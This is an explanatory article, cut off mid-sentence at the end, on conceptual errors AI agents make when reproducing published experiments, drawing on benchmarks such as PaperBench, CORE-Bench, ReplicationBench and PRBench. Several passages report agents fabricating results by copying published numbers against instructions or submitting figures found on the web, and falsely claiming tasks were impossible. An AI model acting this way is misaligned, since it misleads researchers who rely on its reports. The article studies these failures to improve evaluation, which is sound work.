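# Conceptual errors by AI agents reproducing scientific experiments

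## What it means for an agent to reproduce an experiment

Reproducing a published result means obtaining it again from the same data or the same computational set-up. The work is slow. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) notes that in the social sciences, hundreds of trained researchers working together have checked only a negligible fraction of the literature. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI agents can do this work. An agent is a language model that runs code and reads files in a loop until it ends the loop itself. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

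Many attempts fail for practical reasons, such as a software package that will not install or a lack of time. In other cases the code runs and produces a number, but that number measures something different from what the original experiment measured. Researchers have found such conceptual errors in astrophysics, physics simulation, materials science, machine learning and social science.

### From the paper to a number

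Most scaffolds follow a design from 2023 called ReAct. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as a cycle of thought, action and observation. In a reproduction, the agent might read how the original researchers chose their sample, write a script that applies the same filter, run it, see that too many rows remain, and go back to the paper.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test on machine-learning papers, has a typical set-up. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with one graphics processor (GPU), a copy of the paper and a page of clarifications from its authors. The agent had a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, but it could not use the authors' code. It had to produce a set of programs and one master script that would regenerate the paper's results. When the agent stopped, the researchers copied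 everything to a fresh machine and ran the master script, which let them tell computed results from numbers the agent had typed in.

A run usually ends with the agent's account of how it went. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), another test on machine-learning papers, asks each agent what it ran, what it measured and whether it believes the result reproduced, and treats the answers as claims to check. This caution seems right, given the results in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32.1 percent, but 93 percent of the answers were correct, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

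Runs have grown much longer. The master scripts that agents wrote for PaperBench in 2025 ran for 5.5 minutes on average. In August 2026, Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max worked from a single paper for about five days, with no starter code. It wrote 7,600 lines, ran 33 GPU training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026).

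### Kinds of reproduction

"Reproduction" covers several tasks that differ in the understanding they require. Kohler and colleagues summarize a framework by the economists Dreber and Johannesson (2025) that separates reproducibility, which uses the same data, from replicability, which applies similar methods to new data. The framework then divides reproducibility into three types.

- **Rerunning** the authors' code on the authors' data. The scientific decisions are already in the code. The agent has to get it working and pick the right number out of the output.
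- **Reimplementation**, in which the agent writes the analysis itself, using only the information in the paper and the same data. Each decision about what to include and how to measure it now falls to the agent.
- **Robustness checks**, which repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. No published number exists to aim at, and the agent must know which alternatives a specialist would accept.

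An agent replicating a study on new data must also decide whether the new data measure the same thing as the old. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) sets this task for 39 claims from the social and behavioral sciences and requires the agent to find the data. Not everyone uses "replication" in this sense. Starace and colleagues write of "replicating" papers, but their agents were reimplementing them.

### A test for conceptual errors

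A conceptual error is a wrong belief about what the authors measured, how they measured it or what a statistic shows. An error is conceptual if the answer would still be wrong even if the code did exactly what the agent intended. Debugging will not remove such an error, because the fault is in the intention. The agent's intention here means the plan that shows in its trace, the full record of its messages, commands, code and outputs.

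Suppose a school has three classes, with 10, 10 and 40 pupils, and a paper reports that the average pupil sits in a class of 30. This is an average over pupils. Since 20 pupils are in classes of 10 and 40 pupils are in a class of 40, the average is (20 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 60 = 30. An agent trying to reproduce the figure adds the three class sizes, divides by three and reports 20. The agent has made a conceptual error by averaging over classes, which gives a different quantity, even though its code has no bug.

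Now suppose the agent does intend to average over pupils, but its script skips the first line of the data file and reports (10 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 50 = 34. This is an implementation error, and fixing the script gives 30.

The agent might also fail to open the file, declare the task impossible and stop. Giving up early is common and need not involve a misunderstanding. Most of the models that Starace and colleagues tested often finished early, and failed attempts in the trials by Salunkhe and colleagues used on average only 29 percent of their computing budget.

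An agent fabricates a result if it instead copies the 30 from the paper and submits it as its own. The number is correct, but the agent hasn't reproduced the experiment. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents that could see the published results often copied them. They now blank out the results before the agent starts and search the finished code for numbers that weren't computed from the data.

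Finally, underspecification is a fault in the paper. If the authors had written only that "average class size was 30", averaging over classes would have been a fair reading. The agent's answer of 20 would still fail the test, so it is also necessary to ask whether the paper contained enough for a careful reader to choose correctly. Even if it did not, an agent that gets 20, knows that the paper reports 30 and never tries the other kind of average is partly at fault for missing a clue. Starace and colleagues obtained their clarifications from the papers' original authors to keep such gaps from deciding the outcome. Kohler and colleagues gave their agents no such help, and they trace most of the errors to details missing from the papers.

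Real failures are seldom this easy to classify. One reason, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, is that a mismatched result may come from the reading of the paper, the data processing, the model design, the training settings, the computing infrastructure or some interaction among them, and the mismatch often appears only after hours of work.

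One kind of failure can also lead to another. Nadgir and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not load a Java component that the original code needed. It used a simplified calculation that skipped the preprocessing, so it computed the wrong quantity and got a wrong value. Whether this error is conceptual depends on whether the agent recognized that the preprocessing mattered. In another run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition, which is both fabrication and a misreading. Missing details can lead to similar errors. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ambiguous instructions in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing parameters when they could have asked. A reader can judge a guess that the agent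 records, but must otherwise infer from the code how the agent interpreted the paper.

### How researchers grade a reproduction

The simplest method compares numbers. Kohler and colleagues give each reproduced value a letter: A if it lies within 2 percent of the original, B up to 20 percent, C up to 40, D up to 60, and E beyond that or if the sign is wrong. A missing value gets an F. Where results vary from run to run, the tolerance can come from the variation itself. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test in which agents rerun authors' code, uses a 95 percent prediction interval. For *n* repeated runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

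*m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *t* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Checking whether an agent's numbers match the paper's is objective and easy, but an agent can pass despite misunderstanding the experiment. Suppose the three classes have 19, 20 and 21 pupils. The average class size is 20 over classes and 20.03 over pupils, so an agent that computes the wrong average would still be close enough to pass. An agent can also pass without doing the work. Among the 45 tasks in the hardest version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 whose answers an agent could get trivially from files already present. One task required the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default order of colors. Correct work can also fail when the answer key is wrong. One task required the highest value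 on an axis, but the key listed the lowest.

A rubric breaks the paper into many small requirements that are graded separately. PaperBench has 8,316 of them for 20 papers, arranged in trees and written with help from one of each paper's authors. Each requirement at the bottom of a tree passes or fails. Each node above gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, up to a single score at the root. The requirements are of three types: the code appears to implement something correctly, a certain step ran, or the result matches the paper.

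Graders using a rubric can detect a mistake in the method that doesn't change the final number, but only if the rubric's writer anticipated it. For example, an agent that should average class size over pupils but doesn't would still satisfy the item "computes average class size". The item would need to say "averages class size over pupils" to rule out the error. Partial credit also makes scores harder to interpret, since an agent can earn many points for loading data and training models and lose only a few for the one wrong choice that makes its headline result meaningless.

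Grading a single PaperBench attempt against the rubric takes an expert tens of hours, so the benchmark uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. Starace and colleagues compared their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with human graders on individual requirements, and it reached an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds; 1 is perfect.) In RECLAIM, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces every reported number to the execution that produced it, can recompute metrics from saved outputs, and gives zero for a copied or hard-coded result. Its verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the paper agreed with those of human graders at an F1 of 0.82.

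Those figures are respectable, but they average over all kinds of failure. If a judge misreads "average class size" the same way the agent did, it will approve the wrong calculation, and an overall F1 does not show how often that happens. A judge's score also depends on which files it sees. The PaperBench judge ranked the submitted files by relevance and read the top ten. Kohler and colleagues do not use judges for scoring because, they argue, nobody has validated them well for such work. They compare numbers instead and accept the limits of doing so.

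### CORE-Bench and PaperBench

The first version of CORE-Bench drew 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. By 2026, agents had solved this kind of task. Nadgir and colleagues produced a revised set of 39 tasks by correcting faulty ones, removing shortcuts and adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 39 using CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, and several other agents reached 97.4 percent.

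Of the 56 failures that remained in the researchers' wider set of runs, the largest group, 18, came from a wrong metric or computation. Fourteen of the 18 occurred in CORE-Agent, the same scaffold that produced the perfect score, so the tendency to compute the wrong thing does not come from the model alone. When code would not run, agents that found and patched the fault succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for agents that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was about as wide on the 26 tasks where both responses occurred, so it is not just a result of agents rewriting the hardest code. An agent that writes its own code is reimplementing the experiment rather than rerunning it, so it has to remake decisions that the authors had already made, and it can get them wrong.

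PaperBench started from that harder position. Its 20 papers come from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. In April 2025, the best agent in the main trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent. With a second scaffold, which prevented agents from stopping early and prompted them to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1 percent. So a good part of o1's low score reflected how it worked, regardless of what it understood. The researchers also recruited people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, against 26.6 percent for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it gained little after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about a day.

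PaperBench has two versions, so later scores need to be separated by version. The full version runs the submitted code and checks the results. The cheaper one, Code-Dev, only has a judge read the code. Chen and colleagues ran the full version in 2026, with their own multi-agent scaffold, AiScientist, and with OpenAI's Codex. *ReproAgent* (2026), a system that keeps each piece of code linked to a requirement in the paper, used Code-Dev. So did Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8-Max, for the scores it published in August 2026.

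| Version | Agent | Published | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 21.0 | Starace and colleagues |
| Full | o1, no early stopping | April 2025 | 24.4 | Starace and colleagues |
| Full | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 2026 | 29.45 | Chen and colleagues |
| Full | GLM-5 in AiScientist | 2026 | 33.73 | Chen and colleagues |
| Code-Dev | o1, no early stopping | April 2025 | 43.4 | Starace and colleagues |
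| Code-Dev | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReproAgent | August 2026 | 73.7 | *ReproAgent* |
| Code-Dev | Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 88.8 | Qwen |
| Code-Dev | GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 90.5 | Qwen |
| Code-Dev | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 93.0 | Qwen |

The groups used different judges (o3-mini in 2025, GPT-5.4 for Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 for Qwen), so small gaps between their scores mean little, but the rise on Code-Dev is far too large to be explained by the change of judge. The full scores come from older models than those at the bottom of the table. As Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. A score of 93 percent on Code-Dev does not mean that 93 percent of the results were correct. For o1, the one model for which Starace and colleagues report the comparison, scores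 on Code-Dev and the full version correlated only weakly, at 0.48.

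## Astrophysics: mixing up two gas components and choosing the wrong evidence formula

Astrophysicists do much of their research entirely on computers, using data that observatories have already collected, so an AI agent can attempt a whole study. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had agents reimplement 20 astrophysics papers, which they call replication. Some of those papers' authors then read the agents' work and marked the errors. Two of the annotated runs contain conceptual errors that a reader can follow almost line by line.

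### How ReplicationBench works

The benchmark divides its 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the relevant paper. Every task ends in one or more numbers. In an easy one, the agent counts the stars in a Gaia satellite catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). In one of the hardest, the agent has to build the method that a cosmological simulation uses to calculate gravity, working from the paper's description, and then measure its typical error. The papers' authors estimated how long each task would take an expert, on a scale from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks), and the average is 4.1.

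An agent gets the manuscript, the data, a command line and Python, and has up to six hours. A language model first blanks out the numbers in each manuscript that would give away an answer, and the researchers remove the figures. The instructions tell the agent to follow the paper's method as closely as possible, never to submit a number taken from the paper, and to return "None" for anything it cannot compute. The paper's authors set a tolerance for each answer, and a task that asks for several numbers counts as correct only if all of them are right.

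The best of the seven models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 22 percent on average. The figure in the abstract is under 20 percent, which fits the five models in the table below, where the best score is 19.3 percent. The abstract was probably written before Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were added.

| Model | Score (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Right, of those completed (%) | Score without code tools (%) | Score with results visible (%) |
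|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 93.3 | 24.9 | 8.1 | 46 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.3 | 93.9 | 20.6 | 5.4 | 16 |
| o3 | 13.6 | 68.7 | 18.7 | 8.3 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 50.5 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 58.2 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 23 |

Much of the difference between models comes from how often they gave up. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only half of its tasks, but on those it was right about as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, which completed nearly all of them. This comparison somewhat favors Gemini, since agents tended to skip the harder tasks. Even when agents submitted an answer, it was wrong at least three times out of four, so giving up does not explain why every model scored so low.

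These scores are for models from 2025, and PaperBench scores have risen a lot since. Harbor's *replicationbench* packages 90 of the tasks, including those behind both annotated runs, for a common system of running agents, so anyone can now test a newer model on them. Ye and colleagues made a second set of 58 tasks from 11 further papers. A language model drafted these tasks and experts checked them. GPT-5 scored highest on this set, with 25 percent in a single run.

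### Memory and copying

The papers in the benchmark were already public, so a model might have seen the answers in training. To estimate how much this mattered, Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models submit a best guess for every task. No model got more than 9 percent right, with or without lengthy reasoning first. The researchers call this a memorization rate, though it must also include answers that a model could work out or guess. They warn that it is not a strict upper limit, because a model might recall more in a different setting.

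Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.3 percent with code, well above the 8.1 percent it scored when it had no tools and was required to guess. The two scores were the same for o4-mini. That model was not necessarily guessing when it had code, since the normal instructions forbid guessing, but its score gives little evidence that it could do the science.

The researchers also ran the agents on manuscripts with the results left in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score more than doubled, from 19.3 to 46 percent, and o4-mini's rose from 8 to 23 percent. Both had instructions not to use the paper's numbers but copied them anyway, often after several failed attempts at the calculation. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower with the results visible. Each score comes from a single run, so changes of a few points mean little, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 27 points is hard to attribute to chance.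 Without masking, its score would have overstated its ability.

### What the experts found

Ye and colleagues sort the failures into three types. Agents often lacked persistence and stopped early, usually wrongly claiming that they had too little computing power or that the task was impossible. They also had technical failures, where they had the right plan but could not carry it out. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet called its Python tool more than ten times without giving it any code.

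The remaining type, procedural errors, covers wrong corrections and transformations that come from misunderstanding the science, as well as cases in which the agent replaces the paper's central method with a simpler version. Most of the conceptual errors in this benchmark are procedural, but they are not always clearly separate from technical failures. In a run on the motions of nearby stars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied its filters and found that no stars remained, possibly because of a bug. It suspected a units mistake in its distance calculation, tried several repairs, and then settled for a simpler method that measured something else and gave the wrong answer.

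Ten of the original papers' authors rated runs by three models on a scale of 1 to 5. For understanding the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.26, o3 3.25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.08. For execution, they averaged 3.39, 3.03 and 2.81, where a 3 means that the solution basically works, with minor issues. These ratings are much more favorable than the benchmark scores, partly because authors with several papers in the benchmark rated runs on the paper where agents had scored highest, and partly because a single wrong step can spoil every number after it. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), a set of notes by the project's lead author, Christine Ye, gives long chains of dependent calculations as one reason why an agent's best attempt at a paper scores so much higher than its average one.

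A high rating for understanding a task can also mean little. All three models were rated higher for understanding the tasks than for carrying them out, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4.26 for understanding is above the level that the rubric describes as a full and nuanced grasp. In the galaxy analysis described next, the same model correctly identified the goal but measured the wrong gas.

### Two kinds of gas in one spectrum

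Baron, Netzer and colleagues (2024), in *Not so windy after all*, studied five galaxies that are colliding with a neighbor or show signs of a past collision. Each has a black hole at its center that is drawing in matter. Many astronomers think such black holes can end star formation in a galaxy by blowing out its gas. The researchers wanted to find out whether the fast-moving gas in these galaxies was a wind of this kind, and how much gas it carried.

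Hot hydrogen emits light at a few fixed wavelengths, including a red line called Hα and a blue-green one called Hβ. A line shifts to slightly shorter wavelengths if the gas is moving toward us and to longer ones if it is moving away. Gas that orbits with the rest of the galaxy produces a narrow peak, while gas that moves at many hundreds of kilometers per second in different directions produces a broad one. The telescope records the two peaks added together. Baron and colleagues separate them by fitting the sum of two bell curves to each line, one narrow and one broad. They keep the broad curve only if it improves the fit and its brightness in the main lines is more than three times its uncertainty. When they report no broad component at some point in a galaxy, they have looked for one there and found none that met both conditions.

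To weigh the fast gas, they need to know how much dust lies in front of it. Dust dims blue light more than red, so it raises the ratio of Hα to Hβ. Without dust, and at a temperature of 10,000 degrees, the ratio would be 2.85. The excess gives a measure of reddening, E(B−V), in magnitudes:

E(B−V) = 2.33 log₁₀[(Hα/Hβ) / 2.85]

An observed ratio of 4.32 gives 0.42, for example, and a ratio of 4.72 gives 0.51. The researchers also need the density of electrons in the gas, which they get from the relative brightness of two sulfur lines. Dense gas shines more brightly for its mass, so if two clouds are equally bright, the thinner one is heavier. Apart from constants, the mass is

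*M* ∝ *L* / *n*ₑ,

where *L* is the brightness of Hα after correction for dust and *n*ₑ is the electron density. For the result to be the mass of the fast gas, every quantity in the formula has to come from the broad component.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first program fitted two curves to each of the Hα and Hβ lines and stored the narrow and broad results separately. The annotations describe this step as relatively successful, at least conceptually. The next task was to calculate E(B−V) for each component, with an explicit note to use the fits the agent had just made. Instead, the agent wrote new functions that fitted a single curve to each line, stored the result as "narrow", and set `has_broad` to False. It then applied the formula for E(B−V) correctly, but the list of values for the broad component stayed empty.

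Several steps later, the agent calculated the mass of the outflow from its measurements. It correctly took the brightness, extent and velocity of the gas from the broad component, but it took the dust correction and density from the single-curve fits because it had no other values for them. The program produced a mass that describes neither the fast gas nor the calm gas.

The table below uses measurements published by Baron and colleagues, not the agent's output, to estimate how much this matters. For simplicity, it assumes one value per galaxy (or per inner region, for the two galaxies the researchers divide in two) and a complete swap of the narrow values for the broad ones. Under the dust law the researchers use, correcting Hα for dust multiplies its brightness by roughly 10 to the power E(B−V). For the galaxy J080427, the correct calculation multiplies the observed brightness by 10^0.51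 / 40 = 0.081, and the mixed one multiplies it by 10^0.42 / 300 = 0.0088, which makes the mass about nine times too low.

| Galaxy | E(B−V), narrow | E(B−V), broad | Density, narrow (per cm³) | Density, broad (per cm³) | Mixed mass ÷ correct mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J022912 (inner) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 130 | 340 | 2.9 |
| J080427 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 300 | 40 | 0.11 |
| J112023 (inner) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 150 | 200 | 3.1 |
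| J020022 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 100 | 140 | 3.1 |
| J111943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 140 | 640 | 3.4 |

In the other four galaxies the mass comes out about three times too high, so no single factor could correct all five results. J080427 has the largest outflow mass of the five in the published table, but it would rank fourth after the swap. These ratios are rough because the densities have large uncertainties. The agent's actual errors may also have been smaller, because fitting one curve to both kinds of gas gives values between the two.

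The mistake would also have kept the agent from testing the paper's main finding, that the broad components in three of the five galaxies do not look like winds from the black hole. If such a wind pointed toward us, part of it would also move away from us on the far side of the galaxy, where the galaxy's dust would dim and redden it more. In J080427, Baron and colleagues found similar brightness and reddening in the approaching and receding gas, which helped them rule out a wind from the center. The agent could not make this comparison without measuring the reddening of the broad component.

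Ye and colleagues class this run as a conceptual failure, and the label mostly fits, since the functions did what the agent wrote them to do. But the agent had modeled both components correctly shortly before, so it may have lost track of its earlier work rather than misunderstood the galaxy. It clearly got the meaning of its own variable wrong. "No broad component" should have meant that the agent had searched for one and found nothing, but the agent had not searched. The paper separates the two kinds of gas throughout, so it was not the source of the error. Its tasks are also among the easiest in the benchmark, with an average difficulty of 2.2 based on experts' time estimates.

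### Choosing between models with Bayesian evidence

The other annotated run concerns the calibration of a radio receiver. Astronomers are looking for a faint signal from the hydrogen that filled the universe when the first stars formed. In 2018 an experiment called EDGES reported a signal about twice as strong as the largest theoretical prediction. Some researchers suspect that it came from the instrument. *Bayesian noise wave calibration for 21-cm global experiments* (Roque, Handley and Razavi-Ghods, 2020) proposes a better way to remove the receiver's own contribution from the measurements.

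Roque and colleagues describe the receiver with five quantities that vary with radio frequency, and they model each one as a polynomial. If a polynomial has too few terms, some of the instrument's noise stays in the data, and if it has too many, the calibration can absorb part of the cosmic signal. EDGES used seven terms for every polynomial, whereas Roque and colleagues choose the number by comparing the Bayesian evidence for different options.

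The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand. Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10. A model in which the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 0.205. A more flexible model allows any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely in advance. Its best setting, a bias of 0.6, gives the result a probability of 0.251, but most of its other settings fit badly, and the average is 1/11, or 0.091. The evidence therefore favors the fair coin by more than two to one. Averaging automatically penalizes extra freedom, so a more flexible model has higher evidence only if it fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty.

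For their receiver, Roque and colleagues can calculate this average exactly. Their result, printed in the paper, is

*p*(data) = (2π)^(−*N*/2) · [*b*^*a* Γ(*a*\*) √|**V**\*|] / [(*b*\*)^(*a*\*) Γ(*a*) √|**V**|].

Here *N* is the number of measurements, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The symbols *a* and *b* describe what the researchers assumed about the size of the noise before they saw the data, and **V** describes what they assumed about the range of each polynomial coefficient. The starred versions describe the same things after the data are taken into account. The value of *b*\* grows when the model fits badly, which lowers the evidence. The ratio √|**V**\*| / √|**V**| compares the range of coefficients that remain plausible with the range that was plausible at the start. Each new coefficient that the data constrain makes this ratio smaller,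 which penalizes more complex models.

To check the method, the researchers made artificial data in which all five quantities were polynomials of order two, then compared models of different orders. The evidence rose steeply up to order two and then fell slowly. They call this shape an "Occam's cliff", after the principle of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations.

OpenAI's o3 had the task of repeating this demonstration. It wrote a function called `evidence_bic`, which scored each model by

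−(*N*/2) ln(RSS/*N*) − (*M*/2) ln *N*.

RSS is the residual sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the model's predictions, and *M* is the number of coefficients. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a textbook formula, multiplied by −1/2. Statisticians use the result as a quick approximation to the logarithm of the evidence when there are many measurements.

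It is possible to see what the approximation leaves out by taking the logarithm of the equation in the paper. When *N* is large and the assumptions about the coefficients are loose, it becomes roughly

ln *p* ≈ −(*N*/2) ln(RSS/*N*) − (*M*/2) ln *N* − ½ ln|**V**| − ½ ln|**X**ᵀ**X**/*N*| + terms that hardly differ between models,

where **X** is the matrix that turns coefficients into predicted temperatures. The agent's formula consists of the first two terms. The third depends on how wide a range each coefficient could have had, and the fourth on how much the data can tell us about the coefficients. Neither grows with the number of measurements, so statisticians with very large samples often ignore them. But both change when a coefficient is added, and that is the comparison the task was about.

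The two formulas can give opposite results, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 measurements, and adding a coefficient improves the fit by 5 units of log-probability. BIC deducts ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.5, so the coefficient is kept. Now suppose the researchers had assumed beforehand that the coefficient could plausibly be as large as 100 times the noise, so its entry in **V** is 100², and that its column in **X** has an average square of 1. The full formula then deducts ½ ln(100² × 1,000), or about 8.1, so the coefficient is left out. If the researchers had assumed a narrower range for the coefficient, the full formula could deduct less than BIC.

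The agent failed to reproduce the paper's values and put the peak of its curve in the wrong place, though the curve had the right shape, with a fast rise and a slow decline. According to the annotations, the agent reproduced the "spirit" of the demonstration, which is notable because the demonstration is not trivial. Its code also uses the paper's five polynomials and follows the paper's equations for the power that the receiver records from its two internal reference sources. So it could find equations in the manuscript and turn them into code, but it did not do this for the evidence, which was the main subject of the task.

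The annotations attribute the discrepancy to the agent's use of the residual sum of squares (RSS) instead of the root mean squared error, and to its use of the wrong evidence formula. The formula is the more convincing explanation. The code divides RSS by *N* before taking the logarithm, and the logarithm of RSS/*N* is twice the logarithm of the root mean squared error, so the two carry the same information. The formula may not be the only cause, however. With plenty of data and well-behaved noise, BIC usually finds the true order of a polynomial, so a misplaced peak could also point to a fault in how the agent generated its data or built its models. Running the agent's program again with the paper's equation in place of BIC would show whether the formula caused the discrepancy.

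Underspecification explains at most a small part of this error. The annotator's task description gave no advice on the evidence, but the paper gives the full equation. It leaves the prior assumptions as symbols, so anyone using the equation has to supply numbers for them. BIC needs no such numbers, which may be why o3 used it. Nothing in the name `evidence_bic` suggests that o3 confused the two formulas. The model seems to have treated a familiar approximation as good enough, although it was told to follow the paper's method as closely as possible.

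### Why non-experts miss these errors

A grader that compares numbers would mark both answers wrong without showing why. Somebody has to read the run to find the reason, and the difficulty depends on the kind of mistake. According to Ye's notes, agents are fairly open about shortcuts they know they are taking. They often say in a comment that they skipped a step or used a fallback value, and a reader with no special training can spot it. One expert reviewer found an agent that had skipped a fit and "estimated via visual inspection" instead. Ye and colleagues report that language models monitoring the runs can also catch guessing easily.

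Other mistakes have no such comment because the agent did not detect them. Another reviewer found that an agent had failed to resample a galaxy's spectrum before passing it to a standard program for modeling starlight. The same agent had fitted several emission lines within a wavelength range too narrow to contain them all, so its measure of fit was meaningless in those regions. The reviewer based some objections on the paper's text, but others required knowing how such an analysis works. Ye, who has published in astrophysics, admits that many errors in the runs "fly completely over my head".

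The error in the galaxy run is hard to catch for similar reasons. In many places a galaxy really does lack a broad component, so `has_broad = False` looks like an ordinary finding. The instructions told agents to check that their results were physically possible, for example that nothing moved faster than light, but a ninefold error in the mass of an outflow would pass such a check because the published masses for these five galaxies differ by a factor of almost 50. In the receiver run, the agent's results showed a recognizable Occam's cliff. To notice the problem, a reader would have needed to know that the peak belonged at order two, or to compare the code with the equation in the paper.

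It is still unclear how many people could find such errors. Ye suggests testing this by giving the same faulty runs to lay readers, astrophysicists from other subfields and specialists in the exact topic, then comparing which errors each group notices.

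## Physics simulations: naming the right equations and computing the wrong thing

The agents in ReplicationBench worked from telescope data, but a simulation usually starts from equations alone, which the agent turns into a program that produces all the numbers. Papers rarely list every setting such a program needs, and a program with the wrong physics can still run to the end and produce a smooth curve.

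PRBench, which Qiu, Deng and colleagues released in March 2026, has 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics, each based on a published paper. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the tasks. Experts first reproduced every paper, which confirmed that it could be done and gave them reference data. The agent gets the paper, including its figures, and has to write all the code itself. It submits a written analysis of the method, its programs, and data files for the paper's figures and tables. Each task allows between 13 minutes and six hours, and 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory. An LLM judge compares the agent's work with the experts' code and data, which the agent never sees.

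Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, with three runs per task. Codex and OpenCode are the scaffolds.

| Agent | Methodology | Code | Data accuracy | Following instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78 | 43 | 21 | 92 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72 | 36 | 16 | 90 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 61.9 | 22 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
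| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 in OpenCode | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10 | 86 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67 | 17.9 |

Data accuracy makes up 60 percent of the total, code 30 percent, and the other two 5 percent each. For the best agent this gives

0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 3.9 + 12.9 + 12.6 + 4.6 = 34.

A plain average of the four scores would be 58.5, so the total depends heavily on the decision to reward correct numbers over good descriptions. That decision seems right for a test of reproduction.

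No agent fully reproduced a paper. A full success requires every step to be right, from reading the paper to the final numbers, so high marks for methodology cannot make up for bad data. This standard is strict because most of the papers have five to ten figures or tables to match. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of getting each of five figures right, it would get all five right in only 1 run out of 32 on average. The data accuracy score of 21 is therefore more informative than the full-success rate of zero.

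### Replacing the paper's method with a familiar one

One of the tasks comes from lattice QCD, a way of calculating the force that holds quarks together inside particles such as the proton. The program replaces space and time with a grid of points, and it needs to know the mass of the quarks. The paper puts the mass *m* into its equations directly. Modern programs often use the hopping parameter κ instead, which controls how easily a quark moves from one grid point to the next. In the most common formulation, if the points are a distance *a* apart and we ignore corrections from the quarks' interactions,

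κ = 1 / (2*am* + 8).

The agent mistook the paper's *k* for κ, a parameter that sets the quark's mass in the simulation (a heavy quark has a small κ). Writing the program in terms of κ was harmless in itself, since converting between κ and mass takes one line of arithmetic. But the paper uses *k* for the string tension, which is the energy stored per unit length of the field between two quarks as they move apart. Physicists choose κ before a simulation starts, whereas they obtain the string tension from its output.

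This mistake can make the simulated quark mass far too large, as an example with typical round numbers, not the agent's own, shows. Physicists often give the string tension in grid units, as *ka*², which is about 0.05 when grid points are 0.1 femtometers apart. If a program uses 0.05 as κ, the formula gives *am* = 6, or a quark mass of about 12 GeV. The light quarks in a proton have masses of a few thousandths of a GeV, and even the bottom quark's is about 4 GeV. The program would run without errors but simulate matter that does not exist. The error is clearly conceptual, because the agent misunderstood what the symbol stood for and wrote its code accordingly.

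In a task from nuclear physics, the agent replaced the method itself. The paper uses the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations, in which each proton or neutron moves in a potential created by all the others. The potential depends on where the particles are, and where they are depends on the potential, so the program has to work in a loop. It guesses a density ρ, builds the potential *U* from it, and solves

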